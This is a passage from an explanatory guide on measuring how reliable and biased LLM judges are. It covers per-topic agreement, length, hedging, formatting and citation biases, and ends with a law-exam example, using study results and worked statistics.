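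The experiment also differs from current practice, because GPT-2's answers are far worse than a modern assistant's and judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters are among the weakest in use. The human ratings were unusually uniform, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, compared with 0.57 among the three experts who rated research ideas in *InsightPro* (2026). The GPT-2 experiment shows that agreement varied by subject, but it doesn't report leniency for each subject, so it doesn't show whether the judges were most generous where the answers were worst.

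### Agreement by the quality rated

Agreement can differ just as much between the qualities a judge rates. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges rate 240 summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency. They used conformal prediction, which turns a judge's past errors into a range around each new score:

1. Take some summaries that people have rated, and record how many points the judge's score was off for each.
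2. Find the distance that covers about 90% of these errors.
3. For a new summary, list all ratings within that distance of the judge's score.

If the distance is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the list is 3, 4 and 5. As long as the new summaries are like the old ones, the list will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time. A list of all five ratings also meets that guarantee, but is useless. This is how long the lists were on average:

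| Quality rated | Best of the four judges | Worst of the four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Factual consistency | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, although the choice of judge also mattered a lot for coherence. They attribute the fluency result to nearly all the summaries being fluent. That would lower a correlation, but it wouldn't lengthen these lists. If people and the judge had both given every summary a 5, each list would have contained one rating. Lists this long mean that the judges were at least two points away from the human rating about one time in ten or more, which may only mean that the judges rated more harshly than people did.

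They also recommend sending summaries with long lists to people. But for a given judge and quality, the distance is the same for every summary, so a list's length depends only on how close the score is to an end of the scale. A short list around a score of 5 therefore doesn't show that the summary was easy to judge.

The four judges were all older models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested a wider range of judges and found that the choice of judge model was the main source of variation in judgments of whether answers were correct. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, but changed their measure of leniency by 23 points.

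The company could make the same kind of list for each topic, but it would need to calculate the distance separately for each one, because a single distance for all topics could cover 90% of the answers overall while covering 94% on nine topics and 54% on tax.

### Subjects where experts disagree

A judge can't agree closely with experts who disagree with each other. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), agreement between judges and clinicians was 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47–0.71 for diagnosis and safety. On those harder tasks, physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.57–0.73. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes a judge's score of 0.709 on such a test mainly to disagreement between physicians.

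Legal experts show the same pattern in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), where they rated 50 simulated mediations. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.34 on how satisfied the parties were and 0.61 on the risk of a lawsuit. Language-model judges agreed with the experts at 0.23–0.36 on satisfaction. On lawsuit risk, they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

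A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the experts' ratings are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. If the company used the first measure for tax and the second for cooking, its judge would look much better at tax even if it were equally good at both.

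Stronger judges may come close to this limit. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's ratings of research ideas correlated at 0.59 with the experts' ratings, slightly above the 0.57 between experts. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. GPT-6 Astra still fell short of the experts on soundness, the quality they agreed on least.

### A published claim about runs and domains

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim similar to the company's. It reports that its judges "produced consistent and reproducible scores across multiple runs and domains". The judges rate agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Each judge is Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to rate one quality, such as efficiency or logical consistency.

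The judges scored the same agent transcripts five or ten times in each of three domains, as a test of consistency. In the table, alpha is Krippendorff's alpha between runs, and SD is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one transcript, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the share of scores that matched a human score after both were sorted into three levels.

| Domain | Quality | Alpha | SD between runs | Match with human score |
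|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Efficiency | 0.93 | 0.053 | 36% |
| Research questions | Logical consistency | 0.73 | 0.079 | 88% |
| Software | Efficiency | 0.62 | 0.041 | not given |
| Software | Logical consistency | 0.96 | 0.038 | not given |
| Data analysis | Efficiency | 0.81 | not given | 88% |
| Data analysis | Logical consistency | 0.66 | not given | 76% |

The evidence for "across domains" is that the judges' repeated ratings were fairly consistent in each domain. This doesn't show that the agents were equally good in all three domains, or that the scores were equally accurate. Of the four rows with human scores, the one with the highest alpha has by far the lowest match with those scores. In software, efficiency and logical consistency have almost the same SD, but their alphas are 0.62 and 0.96, probably because the transcripts differed much less in efficiency.

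The 36% agreement on efficiency understates how close the judge's scores were to the human ones. On the original four-point scale, 95% of the judge's scores were within one point of the human score, and the correlation was 0.62. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge also deducted points for mistakes unrelated to efficiency, which would make its scores too low but still let it rank transcripts. The data analysis figures come from only 17 transcripts, and the prompts differed between domains. It would be more exact to say that the judges usually repeated their scores in all three domains, and that their agreement with people varied from 36% to 88% in the two domains where people had scored the transcripts.

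### What to report for each topic

The company should publish a row for each topic with the average, the number of questions, a confidence interval and a comparison with human ratings. Three of its ten rows could look like this:

| Topic | Questions | Judge's average (95% interval) | Expert's average for the same answers | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 20 | 8.5 (8.1–8.9) | 8.3 | +0.2 |
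| Tax | 20 | 8.3 (7.9–8.7) | 6.1 | +2.2 |
| Travel | 20 | 9.0 (8.6–9.4) | 8.8 | +0.2 |

The interval is the average ± 0.42 (1.96 × √0.0465), which allows for both the choice of questions and run noise. It assumes that scores vary equally in every topic, which may be wrong. For example, flip rates in *The Coin Flip Judge?* differed between task categories, though each category had only two to four tasks. If one topic's scores vary much more than the others', the company should calculate that topic's interval from its own answers.

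Twenty expert ratings per topic are enough to detect serious leniency but too few for a useful correlation. If the gap between judge and expert has an SD of 1.2 from answer to answer, the average gap has a margin of error of about ±0.6. A correlation of 0.5 from 20 answers has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which used 30 court documents, the agreement between judges and a legal expert was also too uncertain to rely on.

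Subtracting the judge's average leniency from every topic would lower cooking's score too much and tax's too little. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports a similar problem. Its developers' grader was stricter than OpenAI's on one part of a health benchmark and more generous on two others, so no single constant could convert one set of scores into the other. The developers decided to compare models only when the same grader had scored them. The company needs human ratings from each topic to make any correction.

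If experts have time to score only 60 answers, the company should give them six from each topic rather than 20 from each of three topics. The margin for each topic would grow to about ±1.3, but a leniency of 3 points on tax would still be clear.

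## Testing for a preference for long answers

Suppose the company finds that its assistant's answers of more than 300 words average 8.9, while the shorter ones average 8.3. The judge may be scoring answers higher because they are long, but the longer answers may also be better. A tax answer that covers the exceptions needs more words than one that leaves them out, and it deserves a higher score. Length bias is the part of the difference that would remain if the long and short answers were equally good.

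A lack of correlation between length and rating doesn't rule out bias either. If the assistant rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its long answers will tend to be worse. A judge that favours length could then give long and short answers the same average rating.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons. In 2023, Saito and colleagues reported that language models had a stronger preference for them than people did. To measure how much of this preference is bias, a test has to change an answer's length without changing its quality.

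### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik tested this with two sets of answer pairs. For 50 questions on subjects from maths to creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and an expanded version that was meant to add words but no new facts. The expanded versions were about 2.8 times as long on average. In another 25 pairs, a program cut a thorough answer of about 485 words down to about 182, so the longer answer was more complete.

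The length preference is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It is 1 for a judge that always picks the longer answer and 0 for a judge with no preference.

| Judge | Length preference on padded pairs | Picked the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
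| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would get 100% on the truncated pairs, so the last column doesn't rule out a length bias in Llama or the Gemini models. It is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude, which did not favour padded answers but nearly always picked the longer answer when it contained more content.

Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. If Claude declared no ties, the margin of error is about ±0.28, so Claude may have no preference. Llama's +0.44 is too large to be due to chance.

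In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. The table classifies answers by their actual length, so the longer answer in those pairs is the unpadded original, and preferring it may have been reasonable. The paper's list of main claims describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, which contradicts the table.

### Judges that dislike padding

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one more clearly than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded either the worse answer or the better one with redundant phrases, and the prompt told the judges to ignore length. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

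| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, so it made more mistakes when the worse answer was padded. The five models from 2026 had a bias against padding and made more mistakes when the better answer was padded. CALM, the benchmark that supplied the questions, pads only the worse answer. The newer judges look almost perfect on that test because their bias favours the correct answer.

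The judges may have been right to mark padding down. Repetition makes an answer less clear, and some readers would prefer a concise answer even if its wording were slightly clumsier. Nobody collected human verdicts on the padded pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the judges were right. But a company can no longer assume that a longer answer will get a higher score, or that a judge told to ignore length will do so.

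These were all pairwise tests, which can miss smaller effects. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. In 21% of the cases where padding the better answer left the verdict unchanged, it still moved the probability by more than 0.10. Such a shift could change a score without affecting a win rate. The company's judge scores answers separately, so the company needs to test the scores themselves.

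### Why some studies find a large effect and others almost none

Zarei and colleagues compared judges' verdicts before and after equalizing the lengths of summaries. Among first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge picked a winner, and winners averaged 13 to 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length, and a program sent each summary back for revision until its word count was within 10% of that target. After these revisions, the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons in which a judge picked a winner, and winners averaged only about one word longer.

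Some of the original 74% was probably deserved, because a longer summary can report more of the article. Equalizing the lengths removes that advantage along with any bias. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily bias either, because one summary could still be up to 22% longer than another and contain more information. Without human ratings, the experiment shows that length was linked to winning, but not how much of the link was a mistake.

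Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench, where the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In the summary experiment, the correlation was about 0.25 for the first drafts and still 0.16 after the lengths were equalized.

The choice of judge models can't explain this. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both experiments, and all five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21. The judges also don't fall in the same order in the two sets of results. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padded answers, had a correlation of 0.0011, while Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards shorter answers, had a higher correlation of 0.0035.

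The difference between the measures is a more likely explanation. A padding test shows how a rating changes when someone adds words to an answer. A raw correlation between length and rating also depends on which answers happen to be long. If half of the long answers are thorough and the other half ramble, their ratings can cancel out, which may hide a judge's bias.

The tasks also differ. Many MT-Bench pairs have a clear winner, so length can affect few verdicts. The summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and the padded answers had nearly the same content as the originals, so a judge had little besides length to compare. Irrelevant changes can have much more effect when a judge is unsure. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models, such changes flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above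 0.9.

Even so, correlations this close to zero are hard to explain. An unbiased judge should still prefer longer answers if they tend to be more complete, and all 21 judges agreed with people on 79–85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference. Perhaps length and quality are almost unrelated in MT-Bench. Calculating the same correlation for the human verdicts would help test this. Norman and colleagues warn against applying the result to other prompts or tasks.

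### Two tests the company can run

**Padding.** The company picks four answers from each topic, 40 in all, and has a model roughly double their length without adding content. A person checks that no facts were added or lost and that the formatting is unchanged. The judge then scores each padded copy three times, which takes 120 calls, and the company compares these scores with the three it already has for each original.

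With a run SD of 0.60, run noise alone gives the average difference a margin of about ±0.15. The margin will be wider if padding raises the ratings of some answers and lowers those of others, so the company should calculate it from the 40 differences.

Rewriting an answer can change its score for reasons other than length. To check for this, the company can have the same model reword the originals without changing their length, then have the judge score those copies too. If the padded copies average 0.3 points more than the reworded ones, the extra length is the likely cause.

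**Regression within questions.** This test looks at ordinary answers of different lengths:

score = level of the question + b × log₂(number of words) + error

The base-2 logarithm of length goes up by one each time the length doubles, so b is the change in score, in points, per doubling. Suppose three answers to one question have 100, 200 and 400 words and average scores of 8.0, 8.4 and 8.6. The best-fitting line rises by 0.3 points per doubling, so b is 0.3.

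The regression gives each question its own baseline score, so it compares answers to the same question. Some questions need longer answers than others. A question about inheritance tax, for example, may get a long answer and a low score because it is hard. Comparing that answer with a short, higher-scoring one about boiling eggs would make length look harmful.

The company can't use its existing 200 answers for this test, because it has only one per question. It could collect five answers to each of 40 questions, asking the assistant for answers that range from brief to detailed. If lengths within a question have an SD of one doubling, and scores typically lie 0.8 points from the fitted line, b has a margin of about ±0.12. If the company relies on natural variation in the assistant's answer lengths and the SD is only half a doubling, the margin is ±0.25, too wide to distinguish a bias of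 0.3 clearly from zero.

The regression still doesn't separate length from completeness, since longer answers are usually more complete. An expert can help by rating the same 200 answers. If the judge's scores rise by 0.5 points per doubling of length and the expert's by 0.2, the judge adds 0.3 points more per doubling than the expert does. Experts may favour long answers too, so comparing this result with the padding test is useful.

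### What 0.3 points per doubling does to the averages

Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points each time an answer doubles in length, even if the extra words are filler. The table shows how this affects the average ratings for two topics. Answers on both topics would average 8.3 at 200 words, except in the last row, where the tax answers deserve only 8.0.

| | Cooking: words | Tax: words | Cooking: average score | Tax: average score |
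|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers short | 200 | 200 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| All answers long | 400 | 400 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Only tax long | 200 | 400 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Only tax long, and worse | 200 | 400 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

If all the answers are twice as long, every score rises by 0.3. The company publishes 8.6 instead of 8.3, and the SD doesn't move, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distances between them unchanged. (In practice, answers that already score close to 10 have less room to rise.)

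If only the tax answers are long, the bias creates a false gap of 0.3 between the topics. In the last row, the same bias hides a real gap, so the assistant looks consistent. The SD across topics can hide a single bad topic, and it is also a poor warning of this bias, since a false gap of 0.3 would typically raise the company's SD only from 0.29 to about 0.31. Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the error is systematic.

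The engineer who compares this month's 8.6 with next month's score has the same difficulty. If the new version of the assistant writes answers that are twice as long but no better, its average could rise to 8.9. That rise is well outside the ±0.12 margin for run noise, so it would look like an improvement.

### Length limits, adjustments and instructions

A word limit removes most differences in length before the judge sees the answers. It needs to be enforced, because models are bad at hitting a word count. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were within 10% of the target. GPT-OSS-120b did best, with 60%.

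A word limit works well for comparing two models on the same questions. It is less suitable for the company's score of 8.6, which is meant to describe the answers customers get. If those answers are 400 words long, a score for 200-word versions doesn't describe them. A single limit can also be generous for a cooking question and far too tight for a tax question, which would create a new gap between the two topics' scores.

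**A statistical adjustment** leaves the answers alone and corrects the scores:

adjusted score = score − b × log₂(number of words / reference length)

With b = 0.3 and a reference length of 200 words, a 400-word answer that scored 8.6 gets an adjusted score of 8.3. The company has to choose the reference length, because b, the bias per doubling of length, doesn't determine the length at which scores are correct. The choice changes the overall average but not the differences between topic averages.

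The best-known adjustment of this kind is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, so a model could gain from a judge's preference for length by writing longer answers. They used a regression to estimate how much of a model's success was associated with the difference in length, and calculated the win rate it would have had if the answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the regression estimates that its extra length raised its odds by a factor of 1.25. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives the odds without that advantage, 1.2 to 1, which is a win rate of about 55%.

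An adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias. If the judge's scores rise by 0.5 points each time an answer's length doubles, but 0.2 of that reflects better content, subtracting the full 0.5 penalises thorough answers. The company should subtract no more than its padding test and the comparison with the expert justify. It should also publish the unadjusted average.

Instructions in the rubric are the easiest remedy to apply but the least predictable. The judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment had explicit instructions not to let length influence them, and padding still changed their verdicts. Soumik found no prompting strategy that reduced the preference for length in all five judges. One prompt, which combined step-by-step reasoning with ratings on five criteria, including completeness and depth, moved four of the five towards longer answers. Llama's preference rose from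 +0.44 to +0.56, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning without the criteria had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o, so words like "depth" in the rubric can't be the whole explanation.

Giving the judge a list of the facts each answer needs, as suggested earlier for tax, is probably safer than a general request to ignore length. But writing the list requires knowledge of the subject, and padding could still affect how the judge rates clarity.

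After applying any remedy, the company should rescore both the padded copies and the copies with missing endings from the earlier test of damaged answers. The padded copies should score about the same as their originals, and the incomplete ones should still score lower. With Soumik's combined prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer answers fell from +0.40 to +0.32, but the model also picked the complete answer in only 88% of the truncated pairs, down from 100%. The drop was three pairs out of 25, so it could be chance, but a company that rescored only the padded copies would have missed it.

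## Testing for a preference for confident tone and formatting

The company's assistant could word the same tax advice in several ways:

- **Plain:** "You can deduct the cost of a home office."
- **Hedged:** "I think you can probably deduct the cost of a home office."
- **Emphatic:** "You can definitely deduct the cost of a home office."
- **Polished:** the plain sentence in bold under a heading, with a source after it.

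A judge might score an answer lower for hedging, higher for emphatic wording, or higher for polish. It can show any one of these effects without the others, although people often group them together as a preference for confidence. Each effect therefore needs its own test, using versions of the same answer that differ only in the feature being tested.

### How EMBER tests words of certainty and doubt

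*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER. Its first task uses factual questions:

1. The researchers took 2,000 answers, half from GPT-4 and half from Bing's chatbot, and had people label each one correct or incorrect.
2. They listed 20 phrases of certainty and 20 phrases of doubt that language models often use, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure".
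3. GPT-4o wrote one emphatic and one hedged version of each answer, and people edited them to sound natural.
4. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct.

The judge only had to compare the answer with the reference, so the added phrase shouldn't have changed any verdicts. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct.

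| Judge | Correct: plain | Correct: emphatic | Correct: hedged | Wrong: plain | Wrong: emphatic | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 90 | 48 | 53 | 38 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95 | 94 | 92 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83 | 78 | 77 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 | 87 | 89 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 74 | 18 | 17 | 11 |

Hedging lowered the acceptance rate of GPT-4's correct answers by 19 percentage points when GPT-4o was the judge and by 47 points when Llama 3 8B was. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones. Emphatic wording didn't raise the acceptance rate of correct answers with any judge.

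GPT-4o accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, but it was reacting to the wording and not to the mistakes, because the researchers had added doubt to correct and wrong answers alike. A test that used only wrong answers would make this bias against hedging look like accuracy.

In EMBER's second task, the judge sees an instruction with one correct and one incorrect answer and picks the correct one. The researchers added phrases to either answer, both or neither, and showed each pair in both orders. These are the percentages of correct choices when the incorrect answer had plain wording:

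| Judge | Correct answer plain | Correct answer emphatic | Correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 67 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89 | 83 | 72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77 | 70 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 88 |

All five judges picked the correct answer less often when it was emphatic, so they don't simply prefer a confident tone. They picked it most often when it was worded plainly and least often when it was hedged. Clumsy phrasing may explain some of the drop for emphatic answers, one of which reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

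Nine people also judged 100 of the factual answers, with three people reading each version. They were right 87.3% of the time for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. With so few people, the test could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

Hedging can affect a judge's verdict more when neither answer is clearly wrong. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered that to 22.8%. The same judge had rejected only 3 percentage points more of the correct factual answers when they were hedged, but in that test it had a reference answer to check against.

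### Newer tests

EMBER's judges are old, and there is little direct evidence on how current judges treat hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on confident and hedged versions of job interview answers with the same content. The models scored each version separately on a five-point scale, which is closer to the company's method than a pairwise test. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61.

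That makes the hedged scores about 20% lower. The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident scores are. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, the gap corresponds to 1.5 points on the company's scale from 1 to 10.

The models complained about missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, so their explanations would not have made the cause of the gap obvious. The gap may be specific to hiring. Kharchenko and colleagues point out that interviewers often take hedging as a sign of uncertainty, while scientists value it. The experiment included no deliberately wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether a confident tone hides mistakes.

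*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) rewrote one of two answers in a more assertive tone. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the probability of the verdict towards the assertive answer by 0.04 to 0.11. The shift was at most 0.02 with the most robust prompt and 0.08 to 0.14 with another. EMBER's judges, by contrast, marked emphatic answers down. The difference could be because an answer rewritten in a firmer tone may sound more natural than one with "very confidently" inserted.

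### When a hedge should lower the score

A judge can reasonably score "I think water boils at 100 °C at sea level" slightly lower than the same sentence without "I think", because the hedge is needless. However, if the rule for deducting a home office depends on self-employment, removing the hedge from "You can probably deduct a home office, but it depends on whether you are self-employed" makes the advice wrong for some customers.

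If an assistant hedges mainly when it is wrong, a judge that can't check the facts can reasonably treat a hedge as evidence of an error. This doesn't justify marking down hedged answers in EMBER's factual task, because the judges had a reference answer.

The company can have an expert check which of the assistant's answers are correct. If 95% of its plain answers are right but only 60% of its hedged ones, the hedges help customers judge which answers to rely on. If both figures are 90%, the hedges mostly add clutter. The company shouldn't assume a hedge is warranted just because the assistant wrote it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the confidence models express often doesn't match their internal confidence.

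A judge that penalises every hedge can also distort comparisons between topics. Suppose the assistant hedges half of its tax answers and a tenth of its cooking answers, and the judge takes one point off each hedged answer. Tax then loses 0.5 points on average and cooking 0.1, which creates a gap of 0.4 even if every hedge is warranted. If the company changes the assistant to get higher scores, it may remove warnings that customers need.

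### A four-cell test

To find out whether the judge penalises hedges and whether a confident tone hides mistakes, the company needs both correct and wrong answers, each in a confident and a hedged version. "Confident" here means plain wording without a hedge. These are invented average scores for three judges:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
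| Correct, hedged | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Wrong, confident | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Effect of hedging on correct answers | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Effect of hedging on wrong answers | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Main effect | −1.0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

The main effect is the average of the two hedging effects. The interaction is the effect on correct answers minus the effect on wrong answers, so it shows whether hedging affects the two differently.

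Judge X takes off a point for any hedge. It separates correct from wrong answers equally well whether all the answers are hedged or all are confident, but its average ratings will be too low for topics where hedges are often warranted.

Hedging has no main effect on Judge Y's ratings, but needless hedging lowers a correct answer's rating by half a point, while expressing doubt raises a wrong answer's rating by the same amount. This is defensible, because a wrong answer is less likely to mislead someone if it sounds unsure.

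Judge Z is the most worrying. It gives a confident wrong answer a 6.0, so correct answers score only 3 points higher than wrong ones when the wording is confident, compared with 5 points when it is hedged. The main effect of confident wording is almost the same for Judge Z as for Judge X, so the company would miss the problem if it looked only at that number.

The company could choose 20 questions with known answers, write a correct and a wrong answer to each, and make a hedged copy of every answer. Scoring the 80 texts three times takes 240 calls. With an SD of 0.60 between repeated scores of the same text, this variation alone gives the average effect of hedging a margin of error of about ±0.15. The difference in that effect between correct and wrong answers has a margin of about ±0.30. Both margins will be wider if hedging affects some questions more than others.

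The wrong answer should differ from the correct one by one fact, and the hedged copies should keep the same facts and nearly the same length. To check that the hedged copies sound less certain, the company could use a prompt from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which rates a statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1. That prompt gives the maximum score to answers that avoid the question, so it isn't suitable for refusals.

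Adding an emphatic copy of each answer to the test would show whether words like "definitely" change the score. The company should also include a few questions whose correct answer depends on the customer's circumstances, because the hedged answer should score higher on these.

### Headings, lists and bold type

Chat assistants often format their answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Soumik had a model answer each of 50 questions twice, once in Markdown and once in plain prose with the same content, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. The preference in the table is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. Two people also chose between the versions for 30 of the questions.

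| | Preference for Markdown, all questions | Markdown choices on the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown much more often than the two people did. The people chose it 57% of the time, a preference of only +0.14. But one of them was Soumik, and the two agreed on just 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Formatting may be largely a matter of taste, and two people can't show what most readers prefer.

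The preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for maths, but for creative writing their preference scores were only +0.25 and 0, respectively. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. Each of these figures comes from only ten questions.

Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The same instruction made GPT-4o favour longer answers, so it isn't a safe fix for every judge.

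These preferences don't show how many points formatting would add to the company's scores. A judge could choose the formatted answer every time and still give both versions an 8 when it sees them separately. To measure the effect, the company can have a program remove the formatting from 40 answers without changing any words, then score each copy three times. As in the padding test, the average difference has a margin of about ±0.15 from run noise.

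If the company compares two assistants and only one of them likes bullet points, it should also compare them with the formatting removed.

### Citations and other cues in the CALM catalogue

In 2025, Ye and colleagues published CALM, the Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases, a catalogue of twelve biases. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested seven judges for nine of these biases and added some tests of their own. The tests cover citations but not hedging or formatting.

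GPT-4-Turbo invented a book reference, a web address and a quotation for each answer to 150 questions. The researchers added one of these to either the better or the worse answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
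| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with citations, but the other six judges favoured answers without them. Some of the citations were absurd, such as an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela in an answer about a bird leaving its nest. A judge may be right to mark down an answer that makes up a source, even if it is otherwise the better answer. Testing whether judges also mark down answers with genuine sources would require real citations.

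The company's tax answers may cite laws, so an expert should add a correct reference to some copies of the answers and an invented one to others. A good judge would lower the score only for the invented references, but it may not be able to tell which are invented without looking them up.

Emotional tone had a larger effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the median accuracy of the five judges from 2026 fell from 97% to 30%. One angry answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a customer might well prefer the other answer too. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

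Claims about popularity rarely changed the verdicts of the judges from 2026. To measure this, Lukassen and colleagues took the share of verdicts that changed after they added a claim and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the prompt. By this measure, saying that most people preferred the worse answer changed at most 6 in 100 of the newer judges' verdicts, compared with 15 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model also changed at most 6 in 100 for the newer judges.

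The newer judges were also fairly good at noticing nonsense. When the better answer kept its correct result but its reasoning was replaced with nonsense, they failed to react in only 2 to 10 of 100 cases beyond run noise, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But some of the nonsense was as obvious as dividing a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale, and mistakes in a professional-looking legal document are harder to spot.

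### Polished judgments with weak law

The Polish law exam described earlier shows how a judge can miss such mistakes. Karp and colleagues report the marks for legal substance and language separately:

| Judgment written by | Substance (of 90): committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
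| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed about the language of the first two judgments, but differed by 50 points or more on their substance. GPT-4.1's judgment at first looked professional even to the committee, which found on closer reading that it cited irrelevant rulings and dealt with a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Claude's judgment cited articles of law that don't exist. GPT-4o still gave all three judgments nearly full marks for their use of the law, although Karp and colleagues had given it the correct legal analysis.

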